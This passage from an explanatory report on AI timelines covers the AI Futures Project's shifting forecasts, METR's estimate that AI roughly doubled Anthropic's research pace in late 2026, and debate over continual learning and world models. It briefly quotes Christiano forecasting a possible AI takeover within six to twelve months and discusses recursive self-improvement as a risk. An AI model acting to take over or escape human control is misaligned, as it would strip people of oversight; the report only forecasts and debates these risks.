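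Kwa's model also treats uplift as 1/(1 − f), and the ratio of automated to remaining work again rises with effective compute. The main difference is how fast the ratio rises. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold. Under these assumptions, the ratio at first doubles every 5 to 14 months, depending on how readily better AI leads to more automation. The middle of that range is about nine months, and Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end. Kwa also set a higher target of 99% automation, which means a ratio of 99 instead of 19.

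Kwa deliberately left out several things that could speed up progress but still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa defined a wall as growth in computation and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find no new breakthrough and nothing else worth scaling up. This exception is substantial because Kwa's model already includes a slowdown in the growth of both after 2029. The result therefore supports dates in the early 2030s only for someone who expects companies to keep finding productive ways to use more computation.

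### How the authors' medians have changed

These are the authors' medians for when coding will be automated, after any adjustments to the models' results. The April 2025 row is for the superhuman coder and the later rows are for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | – | Mid-2032 |
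| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates because agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

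Their medians for AGI, which they now define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, go back further:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

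Lifland's dates moved most before the group had published any model. The AI Futures Project attributes his early revisions partly to faster progress on benchmarks than he had expected, and says that spending time around people with shorter timelines may also have influenced him. Since April 2025 both forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier again, so a reader who saw only one of these updates could mistake it for a lasting trend.

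The two forecasters haven't converged, either, though they have worked on the same model and seen much the same evidence. Their median forecasts for coding were two years apart in April 2025 and just over two years apart in August 2026. When a reader raised the lack of agreement about AGI, Lifland called it somewhat concerning.

### The chance of a much later date

The authors disagree far more about how late the Automated Coder might arrive than about how early. In August 2026 all three gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the first half of 2027. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. All three assumed that progress would be as fast as is technically feasible.

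With Halstead's inputs, the model produced a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance that it would arrive by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The remaining 20% includes a 10% chance of a date after the start of 2050.

Part of the reduction allows for unknown errors in the model. Halstead also suggested that agents' judgment and reliability might improve more slowly than their technical skill. If coding requires both, uplift would grow more slowly once technical skill was no longer the main obstacle. That would fit the evidence from company work, where agents complete many tasks but have made much less progress toward completing them reliably.

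Some evidence also supported an earlier date. In preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and agents did much worse when METR asked them to design evaluations.

The AI Futures Project told a reader that the model produces long delays because projected growth in computation and human labor slows over time. Two of the group's members therefore give at least a 10% chance that AI won't have automated coding by 2050.

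### How the scenario has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. Their August estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they include and how they average them.

Some predictions were close. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. In August 2026, Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the scenario's prediction of about six months.

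Other predictions were far off. The story had agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The authors saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story by mid-2026. Their biggest miss was predicting that the public would see AI as more important. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no rise at all.

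The authors also use the grade to forecast. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace it would take 28 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until early 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computation and staff. Starting from the 65% pace, they forecast that coding would be automated in mid-2028 and that superintelligence would arrive in mid-2030.

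The measured pace depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's 80% horizons were growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected run of the old model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph originally published, which contained an error. The grade is also weak evidence about the most distinctive part of the scenario, in which agents take over research and make progress much faster, because events up to the middle of 2026 test only whether agents improved about as fast as expected.

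Outside critics doubted that part most. Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change to society. Both criticisms appear in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Inertia is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than in the story, but it is a weaker objection to the date for coding, because an AI company can automate its own work without waiting for anyone else. By November 2026, new evidence from inside Anthropic had persuaded the forecasters that the acceleration had already begun. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027.

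## The October 2026 assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before and attributes most of the increase to AI. If that is right, AI is already speeding up its own development substantially. But most of the evidence is secret, and forecasters disagree about how to interpret the rest.

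### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it could use. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on agents and staff surveys. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

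In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, originally about 100 pages long, before publication. METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

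Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed-up at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, but the private version of the same document was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

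### The doubling in pace

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the change. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

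Anthropic's safety report for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that, judging by public models alone, someone could argue that the Mythos models brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. METR's data count against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. A jump from introducing a larger class of model raises the average pace for that year, but it needn't happen again the next year.

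Other choices change the estimate even more. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, part of the speed-up would be an error caused by setting the starting point too low.

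METR also gives reasons it might be wrong in either direction, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favors tasks that a computer can check. On the other hand, some growth rates have increased again recently, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

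### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so nobody outside the two organizations can check it properly.

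The public evidence for AI's share is much weaker. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, though there were signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

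Code output provides a separate estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with the result.

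### Why a 1.7-fold pace is a large effect

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold pace of progress from AI's contribution alone. The figure is easy to underestimate, because researchers who become 1.7 times as productive don't make progress 1.7 times as fast. As Cotra explains, AI help with research speeds up only the software part of effective compute. If software normally provides a share s of progress, and training computation keeps growing at its old rate, then

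software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1)/s

For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software must improve 2.4 times as fast if it normally provides half of all progress, or about 2.1 times as fast if it provides two-thirds.

Cotra gives researchers' labor and computation for experiments equal weight in producing better software, so that

software speed-up = √(labor uplift × increase in experiment computation)

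If computation for experiments stays on its old trend, labor uplift must equal the square of the software speed-up, which is about 4 to 6. By the same rule, a 1.7-fold labor uplift speeds up software progress only 1.3-fold, and overall progress by 15% to 20%. Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate was far above his range.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress initially requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9. The uplift needed to maintain that pace then rises, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. Cotra therefore suggests that the current uplift is around 10. This is like every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which achieves more than hiring ten times as many people would.

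The figure of 10 is close to the employees' own estimate of 12, which gives some support to both. But the assumptions are loose enough to produce anything from 4 to well over 10, and METR's earlier experiment with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed-up.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The new estimate is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although agents' benchmark scores had been rising more slowly than in the scenario. All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Lifland's previous median for the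 SAR was about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues derive the date in several ways:

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on uplift, using employees' estimates | December 2027 |
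| The same, assuming AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier | July 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method and the extrapolations of automation levels and labor uplift all leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates will be too late if that feedback continues to strengthen. Employees' estimates may be too optimistic, which would make the dates from the methods that rely on them too early. Davidson's model assumes a software-only singularity, a runaway loop in which better software keeps speeding up AI research without more chips. Its forecast of superintelligence in about a year depends on that assumption, so it is of little use to anyone who doubts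 it.

The February date comes from an unusual subset of the AI Futures Model's runs. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI had already matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's November tests, in which its staff found none of the agent-designed evaluations useful. Requiring runs to show that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May makes the predicted date later, because the model must then fit a lower rate of growth.

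The seven similar dates are weaker confirmation than they appear, because most of the methods rely on evidence from the same company, either METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures on its own work. If the 1.7-fold estimate is too high, several of the dates will also be wrong. The AI Futures Project also hasn't settled why its model failed to predict the speed-up.

A forecaster who fully trusted the August model would have started with odds of at least 24 to 1 against such a speed-up. To reach even odds, the forecaster would need evidence at least 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. Benchmark estimates that range from 1.1 to 2.9 can hardly provide that. The better reason for a large change in the odds is that the August model left out too much to justify 24 to 1.

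### Christiano's warning and Mowshowitz's doubts

By Cotra's simple extrapolation from the report, superintelligence arrives within a year if each improvement in AI keeps making the next one faster. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but spoke for himself, went further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel also revised his own forecast after the METR report.

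This is a forecast of harm, so it doesn't translate directly into a date for the SAR or TED-AI. A takeover by AI would presumably require systems at least that capable, which would put them in 2027 at the latest, but people might cause a disaster by misusing less capable AI. Christiano also gives no number for his "reasonable chance", so he wouldn't be proved wrong if summer 2027 passed without such harm. Mother Jones calls the six-month prediction an outlier and reports that most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away.

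Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is less likely than not, though "not so far under 50%". Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* adds that, without a deliberate slowdown, it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore fairly small. Mowshowitz is more critical of how suddenly people changed their minds. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone who believed the company should already have shifted their view much of the way.

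### Money, experiments and a late start

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have argued that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar case about computation for experiments. METR's public finding excludes faster growth in training computation, which is a different input. When AI helps researchers write and test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computation for those tests. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

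software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. One way to see why is to suppose that labor and experiment computation both rise by the same extra factor. On a logarithmic scale, labor then accounts for 55% of the faster software progress. Applied to METR's 80%, that would leave AI with about 44%.

If experiment computation grows in step with labor, AI needs to multiply each researcher's labor by only 2.1 to 2.4, instead of 4 to 6, to produce a 1.7-fold overall pace. That is close to the coding uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo assumed in August, and it fits Kwa's estimate from code output. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's argument has much less reason to move the SAR forward by one or two years.

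It might still be fair to credit AI with the whole effect, since Anthropic would have had less use for the extra computation without AI. But a forecast has to consider whether the company can keep providing that extra computation. Agents can improve without new data centers, but testing their ideas requires chips that the company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster without AI contributing to the research, because the company got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. The best scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such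 acceleration until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so the best models overall aren't improving four times as fast as they were before 2024.

OpenAI's trend stayed steep after 2024, when agents were too weak to help much with research, so the persistence of Anthropic's speed-up for a year is poor evidence that AI is sustaining it. METR's account also depends on a coincidence of timing, because the line stays roughly straight only if the original causes fade about as fast as AI's help grows. That could have happened, and METR has seen evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't. From the public data alone, though, Anthropic's late start seems to explain the speed-up at least as well as automated research does.

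### What would settle the disagreement

The most informative comparison is with other companies, because those with similar coding agents should also speed up if the agents are responsible. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, far below Anthropic's 29 if the two scales are comparable. Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration in October. Both results fit nostalgebraist's account better than METR's. A second acceleration at OpenAI during 2027 would favor METR's account if no new training method explained it.

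Anthropic's own trend will take longer to interpret. At a constant 29 points a year, its models will gain 14.5 points in six months. If the pace doubles over the coming year, they will gain about 17.3. One unusually good or bad model could hide that difference of less than three points. After a full year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, which would be easy to tell apart. But by November 2027, more than half of the dates in the AI Futures Project's table will have passed.

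A direct measurement of labor uplift could give an answer sooner. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the current level of uplift an unusually tractable point of disagreement, because a much higher figure than expected would substantially shorten the forecast, and a much lower one should lengthen the forecasts of some people at Anthropic. It suggested asking employees who have thought carefully about the question and discounting low-value work that nobody would have done without AI. A record of how much computation Anthropic uses for experiments would also test Tadepalli's explanation.

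Anthropic already has most of these figures. McCandlish promised in November that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace. Mowshowitz doesn't want to wait for voluntary disclosure and has backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

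## The argument that agents need a new architecture

Forecasts based on METR's trend line and the AI Futures Project's models depend on the assumption that agents will reach full automation by getting better at what they already do. Many AI researchers doubt this because they think that agents built on language models lack some abilities that every skilled person has, and that nobody yet knows how to supply them. If they are right, the date depends on discoveries, and there is no trend line for predicting when those will happen.

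A model's architecture is the arrangement of computations inside its network. Nearly all language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It splits text into tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. It stores a set of numbers for each token so that it can use earlier parts of the text. These numbers normally disappear when the session ends, and the session doesn't change the model's weights, which are the values that training adjusted.

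In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that most researchers expected to need new ideas, but weak evidence about dates, since the question didn't cover how long those ideas would take. A new idea also doesn't have to be a new architecture. The first reasoning models, for example, came from training the existing kind of network in a new way.

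Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He spoke of a "decade of agents" where others were announcing the year of agents. Agents couldn't learn continually or use a computer well, among other weaknesses, and he thought these problems were solvable but difficult. He based the ten years on his experience of earlier AI projects, not on a calculation. By December he was much more impressed with agents' coding. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy described programming as a profession in upheaval, with people writing less and less of the code. Coding, however, was only one part of his case.

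### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) published the best-known version of the argument in June 2025. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. The models did these jobs passably from the start but never got better, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then giving the next student written notes on the previous one's mistakes.

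Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. A company could in principle adjust the weights after every session, but the same weights support many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. Adjusting weights also takes many examples, and a single employee's mistakes provide only a few. A model learns much faster from text in its current session, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that there is no mechanism for transferring what it learns from this temporary memory to its weights.

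Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. He thought agents might manage a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, because doing taxes requires less of such learning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to training a model and then freezing it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent only ever has a rough picture of it and has to keep correcting that picture from its own experience. They call this the big world hypothesis. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human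 brain uses.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units in a network. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that these resets keep a network able to learn new tasks. Keeping its old skills is a separate problem, so the cure still needs a demonstration at the scale of a modern language model.

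People inside the AI companies have been more optimistic. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With less than a month of the year left, his prediction looks wrong. On November 24, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but couldn't be his video editor.

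### Whether long contexts, notes and retraining are enough

An agent might not need to change its weights if it could keep everything it has experienced in its context. Many employees take about six months to become useful, so Patel asks in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* whether six months of work could fit into a single session.

The obstacle is memory. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its session, while its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for every token of training data, 35 million times less. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. An agent that read 2,000 words an hour, at one token per word, would accumulate a 640-gigabyte record, more than four times the size of the model. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so 1,000 hours of watching a screen would need 320 terabytes.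 Newer methods compress the record or consult only parts of it, and the text from a six-month job may soon fit, but the video is much further off.

A long record is also hard to use well. Models often get worse as their sessions grow, and Amodei told Patel that this may be because companies train a model on short sessions and then run it on longer ones. Patel took this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones. METR's results are evidence against a strong version of that worry, since agents have progressed from tasks of minutes to tasks of about a week.

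Keeping notes takes far fewer resources, and coding agents already do it. They replace old parts of a session with a written summary and can save files for the next one. In 2025 Patel found that an agent would undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary had left out the reason for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less troubled, because once he has worked out how to make AI do a task, he doesn't have to work it out again. An employer who trains a person, by contrast, has to start again when that person leaves.

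Notes probably work better when people can put more of the job into words. In software, the code, tests and error messages already record most of what a newcomer has to learn, which may be why coding agents have improved so much without continual learning. An editor's sense of what will keep an audience interested is harder to write down.

The third substitute is frequent retraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, keeps updating a model that suggests edits, using data from more than 400 million requests a day. But each request teaches the model the same thing, namely whether programmers accept a suggestion. As of June 2026, Patel knew of no successful product that updates a model's weights differently for different users. One user's sessions don't contain enough data to do this.

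A technique called on-policy self-distillation might reduce the data required. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the full record of a long session. Another copy, the student, attempts a task without that record. For each token the student writes, the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to possible next tokens, then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student learns how the experience changes the work without memorizing a transcript of it. The method needs no outside score, and it gives the student feedback on every token instead of a single grade at the end. However, the student can learn only what the teacher picked up from the session, and once the student has made a serious mistake, comparing probabilities for the rest of the attempt is of little use. One proposed fix for such mistakes is to have the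 teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward.

Patel also describes a more speculative idea, "dreaming", in which an agent builds a simulation of its job and practices in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, could probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, partly because it played dozens of imagined games for each real step. A company's customers and internal politics, however, are much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

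Other researchers are changing the network itself. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Google's Behrouz and colleagues, proposes that different parts of a model should update at different speeds, so that some hold recent experience and others change slowly. Gwern's *‘continual learning’ directory* lists the paper alongside SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues. SlopCodeBench measures how coding agents' work degrades over repeated rounds of a long task, a decline that notes and long sessions would have to prevent.

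Patel expects that by the end of 2027 there will be agents that work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and train on what they learned if they got a thumbs up. He no longer thinks architecture is the main obstacle, and suspects the difficulty lies in the loss function, the measure used in training to decide how to adjust the model's weights. If he is right, continual learning would require a smaller change than a new architecture.

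### Learning from few examples

The same problem is worse during training, before an agent starts work. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion would be a million times. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel reckons that Waymo's and Tesla's cars needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years all count as preparation.

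Also counting what people see and touch could raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf get much less of this data and are just as intelligent. He also doubts that evolution makes up the difference, because the human genome is at most three gigabytes and the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning, but the genome is too small to store most of the results.

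Larger models learn more from each example, so perhaps a brain-sized one would close the gap. The Chinchilla study gives a way to check. In its formula, a model's prediction error is

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a company divides its computation between size and data in the best way, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the last term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. D would then be smaller by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people learn in a way that current models can't reach by growing. The formula describes one family of models, but a ninefold saving is so far from a factor of thousands that the conclusion probably survives some error in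 it.

The cost may not matter when a company can spread it over billions of sessions. Putting every accountant through a million practice tasks would be too expensive, but one model can do them all once and then serve every client. This doesn't work for skills that agents can't practice in bulk. Patel argues that computer use has advanced more slowly than coding partly because a thousand copies of an agent can't all rehearse the same purchase on Amazon's website. Clones of popular websites may solve that. Winning a court case or building a business is harder to practice, because each attempt takes months or years and changes the situation for the next one.

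In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) inferred from AI companies' spending that they were not close to an agent that learns like a person. The companies were paying for practice environments that teach models one skill at a time, such as browsing the web or building a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this money would be wasted if such an agent were close. The spending is some evidence of what insiders expect, but a company might sensibly pay for this training to earn revenue for a year or two while it works on something better.

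Replying to Patel in 2025, Redwood Research's Greenblatt argued that human and AI learning differ in degree. People notice whether something went well and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each adjustment, but it was improving at both. Greenblatt also doubted that AI has to learn as well as people do before it can automate AI research. By his estimate, a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and companies would soon be running training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, over 3,000 times as much. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would be far more capable than any person, so human-level learning efficiency is closer to a sign of superintelligence than to a requirement for the Automated Coder.

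### Planning, and a model of the physical world

People plan at several levels. Someone moving house picks a month, books a van, and then works out how to get the sofa through the door. A change at one level alters the others. A language model chooses one token at a time and has no separate part that holds a plan and searches for alternatives. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a basic flaw.

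LeCun's remedy is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the agent does something:

predicted next state = f(current state, action)

An agent with a world model can simulate sequences of actions and pick the one with the best predicted result. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed stacking these models, with one predicting broad outcomes over long periods and another predicting details over short ones.

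LeCun doubts that text can teach a model enough about physical objects, but video is much harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next images. A model trained to predict every pixel wastes computation on details such as the movement of leaves. LeCun's design predicts an abstract summary of the next moment and leaves out unpredictable details. In 2024 he thought the plan would take at least a decade, and probably much longer. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue it.

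The best test of planning in an unfamiliar setting is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then reach the goal without wasting many moves. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored under 1%. That month, Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 1* repeated a description of it as "the only unsaturated agentic AI benchmark."

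That lasted about eight months. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. These scores show that language models can now explore a new environment, form a picture of how it works and plan a route through it, at least in small games.

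Astra's two scores came from the same model, so the 30-point difference was due to the software around it. This fits Marcus's view of coding agents. He credited much of their recent progress to conventional tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, and thought it vindicated his long-standing view that neural networks need to work together with symbolic programs. If he is right, some of the missing architecture may be software around the network rather than a change to the network itself.

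ARC-AGI-3 does not address other parts of the argument. Its games are short, an agent can restart them, and it doesn't have to retain what it learns for a month. Developers also had eight months to train models on similar games. On November 24, after Astra's result, Patel still named quick mastery of new video games as one of people's main advantages. Commercial games are longer and far more visually complex than ARC's puzzles.

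Vision remains a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, all built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason reduced these errors far less than it reduced errors about text. LeCun would predict this of models that learned mostly from text. But the best models missed only a few percent of questions chosen to be hard for AI, and seeing a picture correctly is a smaller problem than predicting what a pile of boxes will do when someone pulls out the lowest one.

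Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI complex, open-ended physical work. AI's slowness in learning physical skills should delay HLMI and full automation of labor much more than milestones that exclude physical work.

### Reliability

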